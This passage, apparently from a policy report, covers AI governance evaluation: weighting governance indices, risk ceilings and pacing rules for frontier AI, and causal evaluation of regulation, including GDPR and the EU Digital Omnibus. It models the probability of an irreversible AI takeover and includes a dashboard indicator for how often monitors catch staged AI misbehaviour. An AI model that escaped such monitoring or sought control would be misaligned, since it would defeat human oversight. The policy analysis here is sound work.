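Suppose the safety scale runs from 0, for 10 serious incidents per million uses, to 1, for none. Policy A has seven incidents and policy B has four, which gives the 0.3 and 0.6 in the table. Now an evaluator adds a third, reckless policy with 20 incidents. A score of 0 now means 20 incidents, so A's safety score rises to 0.65 and B's to 0.8. A then beats B on the geometric mean too, by 0.73 to 0.67, although neither policy has changed. Fixed limits, such as an incident rate that everybody agrees is unacceptable, would prevent this, but somebody has to choose them.

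The result is just as sensitive to the weights. Weighting each goal at 25 percent is itself a judgment that all four matter equally. If safety's weight rises to 30 percent and growth's falls to 20 percent, B also wins on the arithmetic mean, by 0.625 to 0.620. An official can find reasonable weights that favour whichever policy they prefer.

An index's structure can also create hidden weights. Suppose an index measures growth with ten indicators and safety with four. If the two goals get equal weight, each safety indicator counts two and a half times as much as each growth indicator. If the makers instead average all 14 indicators directly, growth gets 71 percent of the weight, even though nobody chose that weight.

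### How published indices combine their scores

The main scoring choices in the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose method Adeleke and colleagues set out, are public. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), the report on its second edition, lists five equally weighted dimensions. Across these, 17 indicators cover government policy, five the work of civil society and 15 enabling conditions. The penalty for using AI systems with unacceptable risks is applied to the final score and is not part of the averages.

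The penalty makes sense, because a government's dozens of good marks shouldn't obscure a dangerous system. But a penalized country can still outrank one with no penalty if its lead is large enough. For example, a country that earns 80 points and loses 10 ranks above one that earns 65 and loses none. A reader who cares mainly about dangerous systems would need to see the penalty separately from the total.

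The AGILE Index, built by a group of Chinese research institutions, combines AI development and governance in a single score. Its four pillars are the level of AI development, the environment for governance, the instruments of governance and their effectiveness. The 2025 edition covers more than 40 countries with 43 indicators, according to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*.

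AGILE is based on the principle that a country's governance should match its level of development. An average can't test this, because a country that scores 0.9 for development and 0.3 for governance has the same arithmetic mean as one that scores 0.6 for both, even though only the second fits the principle. The difference between the two scores would be a better measure. AGILE partly makes up for the weakness of the average by sorting countries into four profiles, from "all-round leaders" to "foundation seekers", and the World Economic Forum argues that the index is more valuable for revealing gaps than for ranking countries.

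In the index, countries that publish data on their AI governance also score markedly higher on the maturity of their institutions. The World Economic Forum takes this to mean that transparency drives progress. That may be true, but evaluators can also give more credit to a country whose documents they can find. AGILE reports a gap of over 40 percentage points between high-income and middle-income countries in their capacity to implement rules. Some of that gap is surely real, because regulators cost money, but some may likewise reflect how much each government puts online.

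Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries mainly by how much AI activity they have. Its 2024 version combines 42 indicators for 36 countries in eight pillars, which include research, the economy, infrastructure, policy, public opinion and responsible AI. It rescales each indicator between the lowest and highest country, so a country's score can change when another country pulls ahead. It then adds up the indicators with weights, which works like the arithmetic mean of policies A and B.

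The responsible AI pillar mostly counts research papers on subjects such as fairness and privacy, so a country can raise its responsibility score by publishing more, whatever its companies do. The policy indicators are similarly limited. Stanford HAI, which runs the tool, says in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that its data on national AI strategies show what governments intend, not what they have achieved. The tool suits an investor who wants to know where AI is most active, but a minister would learn very little from it about whether a safety law works, because the law could prevent serious harm without changing any of the indicators.

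The tool's best feature is that users can change the weights. Someone who thinks infrastructure counts for too much can reduce its weight and see whether the ranking changes. If the leading country stays in front under every reasonable set of weights, people can trust its lead without agreeing on values. If the ranking changes easily, as it does for A and B, the policies are close and the choice between them depends on priorities. Governments could publish this test with their own scores, including the four separate marks, the total under several sets of weights, and the smallest change in weights that would reverse the result. For A and B on the arithmetic mean, moving a little over 4 percentage points of weight from growth to safety would reverse it.

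## Setting limits instead of trading goals off

For some goals, a government can set a limit instead of choosing a weight. A limit is either a floor, such as a minimum safety score, or a ceiling, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents. A policy that breaks a limit fails, however well it does on everything else. The government reports the remaining goals separately, and ministers choose among the policies that pass. As with indicators, officials have to fix the limits and the rule for reaching a verdict before the results come in.

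### Applying a floor

In the earlier comparison, policy A scored 0.30 on safety and policy B scored 0.60. With a safety floor of 0.5, B passes and A fails. The choice between the arithmetic and the geometric mean no longer matters, and A would fail even with perfect scores on the other three goals. The disagreement is then about where to set the floor, because both policies would pass at 0.25 and neither would at 0.65.

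A floor on a score has the same weakness as the score, because adding the reckless third policy would raise A's score above the floor. Stating the limit in the original unit avoids this problem. On the first scale, a floor of 0.5 means a ceiling of five incidents per million uses, and A exceeds that ceiling whatever other policies the evaluator adds.

Measurement error also matters near a limit. If B's rate of four per million comes from 40 incidents in 10 million uses, the true rate could plausibly be between 2.9 and 5.4, so B might be over the ceiling. If it comes from 200 incidents in 50 million uses, the range is 3.5 to 4.6 and B is clearly under the ceiling. The government has to decide beforehand how to treat uncertain cases like the first.

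A score that multiplies the goals might seem to make floors unnecessary. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes one for the effects of automation on society:

Human Utility Factor = agency × wellbeing × economic stability

Agency covers employment, adequate pay and what happens to the hours that automation frees. Wellbeing covers time for family and rest. Economic stability is income per person, adjusted for inequality and employment. Like the geometric mean, the factor falls to zero if any part does, but otherwise a gain in one part can make up for a loss in another. If agency halves and wellbeing triples while economic stability stays the same, the factor rises by half.

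Kandasamy's simulations ran into this problem. Software agents that learned by trial and error, with the factor as their only reward, reached a high score with a lot of automation and little redistribution, so workers got back few of the hours saved. Kandasamy concludes that a regulator has to enforce a separate floor on redistribution. The right level for that floor is unclear. Kandasamy puts the American threshold, below which any automation lowers the factor, at about 42 percent of the hours saved. The inputs listed alongside the formula give about 24 percent, presumably because the simulations used different values.

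### Choosing what to limit

A limit can apply to computing power, to capability or to risk itself. The EU's AI Act uses computing power and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 calculations. AI companies mostly use capability, according to *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded. The Forum acknowledges that capability is an indirect proxy for risk, though a closer one than computing power.

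AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which a group of AI forecasters published in August 2026, describes four limits that the US government could impose:

- Under a pause, companies stop improving their most advanced models and use all their compute to serve customers.
- Under compute floors, at least 70 percent of compute goes to customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that the company publishes.
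- Under a model lag, companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research.
- Under a risk ceiling, no company may run more than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month, as estimated by outside assessors.

The publication requirement exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that secretly did capability research with this compute would pay the whole cost and then have to share the results with its rivals. The group thinks a risk ceiling would be the best of the four if governments ran it well, because companies could go faster by becoming safer, but that it also needs the most preparation.

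The 1 percent figure comes from a worked example. The group supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to get from automating all software engineering to beating top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. It guesses that regulation could cut this chance to about 40 percent without losing the lead over China. Spread over 18 months and three companies, a 40 percent chance is about 1 percent per company per month. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the monthly figure would be about 0.6 percent.

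A 1 percent limit is extremely lax by aviation standards. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour. The group makes the same comparison but still expects companies to find it extremely hard to stay below 1 percent.

### A ceiling and a deadline together

A government that caps risk will usually also want to cap delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out when a government can promise both. The model covers the same 18 months as the AI Futures Project's example.

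As in Gan's other model, a laboratory divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent, and total compute doubles every six months. Capability runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors, so capability takes only about three months to rise from 0.5 to 1.

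There are two sources of danger. Running a model is dangerous for as long as it runs, and training a stronger one adds danger however slowly the company does it. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

hazard per month = (hazard of running the model + hazard per step × pace) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A month of safety research with the usual 5 percent of compute reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Putting all the compute into safety, 20 times as much, makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast because extra compute has diminishing returns.

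Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the probability of a catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

Gan sets the ceiling at 4.9 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The deadline allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

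Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, or an average of about 11 days until a catastrophe. That is 57 times the ceiling, so S has to reach the natural logarithm of 57, about 4.05. If all compute goes to safety, S grows by 0.236 a month and reaches that level in 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times (17.2 / 30) as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could keep both promises.

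This is a minimum, because the laboratory also has to develop the models. Gan's solution is for the laboratory to put all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months. Compute quadruples in that time, so the laboratory can then run the research programme it would have run at full speed, exactly a year late, with an eighth of its compute instead of a half. The other seven eighths stay in safety research. Under this plan, the laboratory keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

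At that level of productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The comparison slightly understates the plan's benefit, because the 75 percent figure is for fully productive safety research. With fully productive research, the plan leaves a 2 percent chance.

The drawback is that customers get no service for 30 months. They lose all the value of the first two years of services but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because the model assumes that AI services improve so fast that most of the five-year value comes late. Neither figure accounts for the chance that a catastrophe prevents people from enjoying the services, which makes the full-speed path look better than it is.

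### Judgments in place of data

The 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent, the year's lead and the three companies are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from them by treating the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause during which compute stays constant. The whole result depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger, including the survey medians of 5 to 10 percent mentioned earlier.

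Better evidence on productivity would help a lot. If a government could rule out productivity below the value Gan assumes, the version of the plan that gives up the fewest services would need only 7.5 months of learning. It would give up 4.1 percent of services over five years instead of 13 percent, though still about half of those in the first two years, and would leave a risk of 8 percent. But if half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful for stronger models, learning first needs research to be about 7 percent more productive than assumed. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the plan gives up 43 percent of services over five years.

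A monthly ceiling also gives less protection than it appears to. Thirty months at 4.9 percent a month add up to an H of 1.48, or a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, which is no better than full speed. The outcome depends on how companies comply. The table shows Gan's results for different rules. Each rule uses up a year of delay except the last, which causes none. Full speed carries a 75 percent risk in both columns.

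| Rule | Risk with research as productive as assumed | Risk with research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 16 percent | 60 percent |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20 percent | 54 percent |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 63 percent | 69 percent |
| Ceiling, slowing only when the company reaches it | 65 percent | over 99 percent |
| Model lag | 68 percent | 87 percent |
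| More safety compute, taken only from customers | 46 percent | 68 percent |

If a company develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, it spends the extra year running its most dangerous models, and gets little protection from that year if safety research is weak. A company that learns first can meet the same ceiling and deadline with a 2 percent risk. A government that wants to limit catastrophe should therefore cap total risk over the whole period, perhaps alongside a monthly limit.

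The AI Futures Project prefers a late slowdown, when the danger is greatest and stronger models can help with safety research. In Gan's basic scenario, a one-year pause works best at the start. Even if research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is month nine, and waiting until then lowers the risk from 30 percent to 27 percent. On these numbers, timing matters less than whether the pause is used for safety research.

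### Speed limits that change with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue for caps without relying on any estimate of how productive safety research is. In their model, a company irreversibly scales up a technology, and people learn about the dangers both by using it and by waiting. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but wants to go faster, because it bears only part of any harm or takes an outsized share of the gains.

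The regulator works out how far it would take the technology at each date, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. It charges the company nothing for staying below that limit. If the company goes slower, it has probably learned something worrying, and since it is less cautious than society, society would want to slow down too. The regulator therefore never does worse than if it had controlled the technology directly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of charges and limits has a better worst case. Where the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only such system that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

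The government fixes the method for setting the cap in advance, and the cap itself changes as evidence comes in. This seems right for AI, where a number chosen in 2026 could be badly wrong by 2028. But the model has only one company and no foreign rival, and rivalry is the reason for Gan's deadline. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

### Who sets the limit

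In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts surveyed in late 2024 generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. This leaves open who should estimate the risk.

The AI Futures Project proposes giving outside assessors the same access to a company as its employees have. The government would combine their estimates in a weighted average. Suppose five assessors with equal weights put a company's yearly risk at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 3 percent. The average is 0.98 percent, so the company just meets a ceiling of 1 percent. If the most worried assessor said 4 percent instead, the average would be 1.18 percent and the company would fail, although the median would still be 0.5 percent. Whoever chooses the assessors and the averaging method therefore has a large influence on whether a company passes.

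The group acknowledges other weaknesses. Companies would press the assessors to find them safe, and a hostile government could use a limit based on judgment to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with compute shares that apply equally to everyone. Assessors are also not used to giving numerical estimates. A recent report on AI risk by METR, which had access to company information, gave none.

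Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to help set limits. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Companies know the most about what is feasible, but they also benefit from loose limits, so the evaluators would need the power to publish what they find.

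### When no option meets every limit

Limits can conflict with each other. In Gan's model, the deadline allows a 12-month delay in development, but staying under the risk ceiling requires a delay of 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The government then has to relax a limit, improve safety research or find a less dangerous final model. It should say in advance which limit it would relax, because once the limits conflict, each side will have a reason to argue that the other's should be relaxed.

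The AI Futures Project would loosen the risk limit if China sped up. This is reasonable for anyone who thinks losing the lead is also dangerous, but it makes the limit depend on a rival's behaviour. The other approach is to relax the deadline by getting the rival to slow down too. Writing for the same group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

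Amodei (2026) is more optimistic and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Much of this disagreement is about Gan's unmeasured quantity, the productivity of safety research. If that research is productive enough, a year of delay is sufficient. Otherwise, no domestic limit can be both strict and short.

Limits also take time to become law. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that writing a federal rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months, after which companies can sue and a judge can suspend it. The dangerous period in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months at full speed, so a government that starts writing the rule when the period begins could finish too late. The AI Futures Project suggests trying out a small safety share, 5 to 20 percent of compute, before it is needed.

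If a safety floor of 0.65 rules out both A and B, the country keeps its present policy, which may be less safe than either. The rule should therefore apply the same limits to the present policy.

### The unlimited price

Economists object that a strict limit implies an unlimited price. Suppose that one policy causes 4.9 serious incidents per million uses and another causes 5.1 but adds £20 billion more to output. With 10 million uses, the difference is two incidents. A ceiling of five per million rules out the second policy, and would do so even if the extra output were £200 billion. Below the ceiling, preventing further incidents counts for nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo express their speed limit as a charge of zero up to the cap and infinity beyond it.

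One reply is that whoever chose the limit already weighed the losses it would cause, so the value it puts on safety is finite. But that value is hidden and depends on beliefs about risk. Gan finds that if the full-speed risk were 5 percent instead of 75, and the ceiling fell in proportion, the learn-first plan would need the same productivity as before and customers would lose the same 13 percent of five-year services. By the model's formula, though, the plan would cut the risk from 5 percent to about 0.3, instead of from 75 to 8, so customers would give up about 14 times as much service for each percentage point of risk removed. A government can answer the objection by publishing, next to each limit, what would be gained and lost by tightening or loosening it slightly. If a small relaxation would bring huge gains, the limit is probably too strict.

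It also matters which goal gets the limit. When Gan caps lost services at 11.5 percent of what customers would get during the 18 months, the risk falls only to the 51 percent mentioned earlier. Capping the risk instead lowers it to 8 percent but removes all services for 30 months. Both rules still trade off safety against services, and a government that says it has a limit on risk should be able to show that it accepts the loss of services.

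Limits can also be softer. IFP, an American think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company passes a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. The company could still continue the research at a price. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a price tends to work better when harm rises gradually, and a strict limit when harm rises steeply past some point. By that reasoning, a price suits ordinary error rates, while a strict limit suits an irreversible loss of control.

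### A sample dashboard

The table shows what a government could publish a year after a national AI policy began. All the figures are invented, and the ranges in brackets show the uncertainty. For the chance of catastrophe, the range runs from the assessors' lowest estimate to their highest.

| Goal | Indicator | Before | Now | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Serious incidents per million uses | 6.0 | 4.0 (3.5 to 4.6) | At most 5 | Within |
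| Safety | Assessors' average estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe | 1.2 percent | 0.98 percent (0.1 to 3) | At most 1 percent | Barely within |
| Control | Staged misbehaviour that company monitors catch | 60 percent | 80 percent (65 to 90) | At least 70 percent | Unclear |
| Equity | Eligible claimants refused a benefit in the worst-served region | 4.8 percent | 4.2 percent (3.7 to 4.7) | At most 5 percent | Within |
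| Growth | Longest wait for a safety test before release | No tests | 6 weeks | At most 12 weeks | Within |
| Growth | Businesses that use AI | 12 percent | 18 percent (17 to 19) | None | Reported only |

The government would publish the rule for a verdict before the policy starts:

1. The policy fails if the whole range for any indicator lies beyond its limit. For the chance of catastrophe, only the average counts.
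2. The policy passes if every range lies within its limit. Ministers then compare it with other passing policies on the figures that have no limit.
3. If a range crosses a limit, officials collect more data by a fixed date. Until then, they treat a safety or control limit as broken and any other limit as met.
4. If no option meets every limit, the limit on waiting time gives way first. Only parliament can change a safety or control limit, and the new one applies from the following year.

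In the catastrophe row, whether a policy passes depends on the average of the assessors' estimates, because the estimates may never converge and a rule that used their whole range would probably fail every policy. The dashboard should also have few limits. If a policy only just met each of 20 limits, the probability that at least one 95 percent range would fall wholly on the wrong side of its limit by chance is about 40 percent, assuming independent errors.

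It is not yet clear from these figures whether the policy passes. The range for control is wide because the companies staged only 40 attempts at misbehaviour, of which their monitors caught 32. Until the evidence improves, officials have to act as though the monitors were inadequate, for example by holding back new releases. If the companies staged 200 attempts and the monitors again caught 80 percent, the range would shrink to between 74 and 85 percent, and the policy would pass.

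## Telling whether governance caused the result

In the sample dashboard, serious incidents fell from 6.0 to 4.0 per million uses after the national policy began. The country is within its limit, but the policy may have had nothing to do with the drop, because AI models may have become more reliable everywhere that year. To credit or blame a policy, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). The best way to do that is usually to compare the people or companies the policy covered with similar ones it didn't.

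### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

The simplest estimate of a policy's effect subtracts the baseline from the figure after the policy. This assumes the figure would have stayed the same without the policy, but in AI much changes every year. Bellon and colleagues report that the share of British businesses using AI almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, when Britain had no general AI law. Almost any rule that began in 2023 would have appeared to raise adoption, even one that slowed its growth.

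Governments also tend to act just after something has gone wrong. Suppose a country has about 100 serious incidents in a normal year, with some variation due to luck. Parliament passes a law after a year with 130, and the next year has 100 again. The minister can announce a 23 percent fall even if the law did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Using the average of several earlier years as the baseline reduces the error it causes.

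Companies may also change their behaviour before a law starts. If they withdraw risky products six months early, a baseline from those six months already includes part of the law's effect, and the law will look weaker than it was.

### Comparing two changes

The difference-in-differences method compares the change in a place with a policy to the change in a place without it. For example, it could compare a region that introduces a rule on business use of AI with a neighbouring region that doesn't.

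| Businesses using AI | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the rule | 10 percent | 16 percent | +6 points |
| Region without it | 11 percent | 19 percent | +8 points |
| Estimated effect | | | −2 points |

A before-and-after comparison would put the rule's effect at +6 points. Comparing the two regions only in the second year would put it at −3, but one of those points was there before the rule began. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other region's 8-point gain from the 6-point gain, which removes both the earlier gap and the growth the regions had in common. This gives an effect of −2 points, meaning that the region with the rule would have reached an estimated 18 percent without it.

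The estimate depends on the assumption that adoption in both regions would have risen by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe whether that is true, but earlier years provide some evidence. If adoption had risen by 3 points in the first region and 4 in the second the year before, the gap was already widening by a point a year, and the rule may explain only the remaining point of the estimate.

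The assumption also depends on whether change is measured in percentage points or as a percentage. If both regions would have grown by the same percentage, the first would have reached 10 × 19 / 11, or 17.3 percent, and the estimated effect would shrink to −1.3 points. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results and report both estimates if they differ much.

Sampling error can hide an effect of this size. If the figures come from surveys of 2,000 businesses in each region each year, the margin of error on the −2 is about 3 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 10,000 businesses in each survey, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. Even without sampling error, something else could have affected one of the two regions, such as a large employer closing, so studies with many regions are more convincing.

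The rule can also affect the region without it. A chain with shops in both regions may follow the rule everywhere, which lowers adoption in the neighbouring region and makes the estimated effect too small. If businesses move their AI projects across the border instead, the estimate will be too large.

A loss of 2 points doesn't make the rule a failure, since the same calculation on serious incidents might show a gain that the government values more.

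### The evidence on regulation and innovation

The most common claim about the drawbacks of rules is that they slow innovation. Few AI rules have been in force long enough to test this, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other laws and from modelling.

One of the largest estimates concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how companies handle personal data since May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of new apps then fell by 47.2 percent.

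The apps that left had few users and accounted for about 3 percent of usage. The missing new apps matter more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. The researchers used a model of how people choose apps to estimate that having fewer to choose from would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third.

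The study by Janßen and colleagues is mostly a before-and-after comparison. They looked for a comparison group but concluded that "the world lacks untreated regions", because the law covers any company that handles EU residents' data. In the year after the law began, 42.1 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared. In six other countries, including India and Japan, the figure was between 37.7 and 50 percent. Either the law affected apps worldwide about equally, or something else caused them to disappear.

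A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests that Google's removal of outdated apps might explain the fall in the number of apps in its store. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps whose developers had not updated them for recent versions of Android, its first purge on that scale in the store's ten years. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day, about two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar fall.

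Janßen and colleagues do have evidence that points to the law. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts, were about twice as likely as others to disappear within a quarter. But Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy rules, which could have produced the same pattern. The evidence on new apps is stronger, because their number fell by about half in Apple's store too. Google's removals can't explain that, though a maturing market might. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The GDPR therefore probably reduced the supply of apps, but this evidence doesn't establish that it removed a third of them.

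The study's privacy result shows how much an earlier trend can matter. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions was 6.5 percentage points lower after the law, but only 2.3 points lower once the researchers allowed for a decline that had already begun. The researchers present their welfare estimate as a cost for policymakers to weigh against the law's other objectives, because it leaves out privacy benefits that consumers don't notice.

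Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, have a better comparison group. In France, a company that reaches 50 workers must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. A company with 48 workers is otherwise much like one with 52, so a sudden change near 50 probably comes from the law. The share of companies that file patents drops just below the threshold, as if companies there were avoiding growth.

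Different kinds of companies might still cluster below 50 employees, so Aghion and colleagues added a second test. Companies normally innovate more when foreign demand for their products rises. Those just below the threshold responded much less, presumably because growth would bring the new duties. Using a model to extend these results to the whole economy, the researchers estimate that the rules reduce innovation by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual economic growth from roughly 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The loss was confined to incremental patents. A breakthrough can carry a company far past the threshold, so the duties do little to discourage one.

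These were labour laws, and the comparison is most reliable for companies with about 50 workers, so it is of little use in judging a rule for an AI laboratory with thousands. It may be more relevant to the AI Act's simpler paperwork for small companies, since any size limit gives companies a reason to stay below it. Researchers could check whether companies stay small to keep the simpler paperwork.

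The third estimate, Bellon and colleagues' model of the British economy, is about AI itself. In the model, halving regulatory constraints adds 1.24 percentage points to output after five years and 1.72 after ten, on top of the 3.26 and 7.96 percent that AI would add anyway. Bellon and colleagues assume that regulatory uncertainty holds back 20 percent of potential AI adoption, but that figure is the share of surveyed executives who reported significant regulatory limits, not a measure of lost adoption. If the true figure were 10 percent, the gain would presumably be about half as large.

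The model is useful for comparing policies under the same assumptions, but it can't show that regulation has cost Britain anything. It also supports clearer rules more than weaker ones, because the gain comes from telling companies what the law allows. The remaining half of the constraint represents real safety requirements, such as a doctor's responsibility for clinical decisions.

Some researchers argue that rules can increase innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies which found that environmental regulations tend to encourage innovation. This is plausible because a company that has to cut pollution has a reason to invent cleaner methods. But a rule can increase one kind of invention and reduce another, so an evaluator should look at the type of innovation as well as the amount.

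The most prominent reply concerns Europe's weakness in technology, which American politicians often attribute to its laws. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that other institutions explain the gap. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* lists four of them:

- Europe's digital market is still divided along national lines.
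- Start-ups depend on cautious banks because venture capital is scarce.
- Bankruptcy laws and attitudes to risk make failure costly.
- Immigration rules make it hard to attract foreign talent.

Bradford's argument is a good reason to reject a simple comparison between heavily regulated Europe and lightly regulated America, since the two differ in so many other ways. But it doesn't show that digital rules don't impede innovation, which Bradford accepts they may sometimes do, and it doesn't measure how much of the gap each institution explains. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of lasting differences such as bankruptcy law, as long as they affect the level of innovation and not its growth. They might affect growth too, because a region with more venture capital can exploit a new technology faster. In that case, innovation in the two places would have grown at different rates even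 without the rules.

Businesses use AI at similar rates on both sides of the Atlantic. Bellon and colleagues put business adoption in mid-2025 at 37 percent in the EU, 36 percent in the United States and 34 percent in Britain. Most of the AI Act's duties had not begun by then, so these figures don't show how the act will affect adoption. They do suggest that Europe's problem is with building AI companies.

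| Evidence | Comparison | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janßen and colleagues | An app market before and after the GDPR | A sudden change when the law began | No unaffected group, and Google changed its own rules |
| Aghion and colleagues | Companies just below a legal threshold and companies further from it | How companies respond to a threshold | Covers labour law, and the national figure needs a model |
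| Bellon and colleagues | A simulated economy with and without reform | What follows if the assumptions hold | The burden of regulation is an assumption |
| Bradford | American and European institutions | That the gap has other plausible causes | Cannot measure how much each cause matters |

On this evidence, some rules probably discourage small companies and minor improvements. But there is no reliable figure for the cost of an AI safety law, let alone one that a minister could use to explain Europe's position.

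### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU recently had to make such a judgment about its AI Act. The act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a benefit, or that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage data carefully, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible.

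In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing these duties because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were not ready and some countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to move the duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

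The European Commission estimated that its proposal would save about €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. It relied mainly on its own analysis, which drew on existing data, consultations and the original assessment of the AI Act. Its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a separate figure of up to €5 billion by 2029 for a wider package that also changes rules on data and cybersecurity.

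*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, breaks down a slightly different total of up to €429.5 million in savings a year. The largest part, €222.75 million, comes from dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Postponing the high-risk duties saves €68 million to €204 million, and extending simpler rules to somewhat larger companies saves €2.5 million. So more than half of the estimated savings come from measures other than the delay, which was the main purpose of the law.

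The estimate is also for a different law from the one that passed. The Commission wanted to replace companies' training duty with a duty on governments to promote knowledge of AI, but *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that companies kept a weaker version of their duty in the final deal. The saving on training should therefore be smaller than €222.75 million. The savings from the delay also can't recur every year, because the delay ends in 2028 and companies will then have to pay most of the set-up costs they put off.

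The Commission did not estimate how much protection people would lose. It carried out no separate impact assessment, saying that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But an assessment could have compared the Commission's proposed dates, which depended on when the standards were ready, with the fixed dates that an industry association wanted and the legislators chose. The Commission also wrote that it did not expect the proposal to change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements would stay the same. That reasoning leaves out the people whom high-risk systems judge before those requirements apply.

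A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what an estimate could have looked like. In the earlier example, a benefits office wrongly refused 350 more people a year after it introduced an AI system. If the high-risk duties would have prevented this, a 16-month delay would lead to about 470 more wrongful refusals at that office. If each refusal costs a claimant €5,000, the saving from the delay equals the losses from 13,600 to 40,800 refusals, or about as many as 29 to 87 such offices would produce over the same period. With real numbers, officials could have found out whether the EU is above or below the break-even point.

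The loss may well be smaller than this suggests. Caroli, who judges the outcome fairly balanced, notes that many people considered the original deadline unworkable without finished standards, and companies that don't know how to comply may not protect anyone. An assessment would have had to compare the delay with a muddled start in August 2026, not a perfect one.

Industry groups generally welcomed the proposal. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, wanted the duties to apply only from a year after the standards were in place. Others found the EU's whole simplification campaign too slow. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that an official at the employers' federation BusinessEurope described the effort as "drowning in the inertia" of negotiations.

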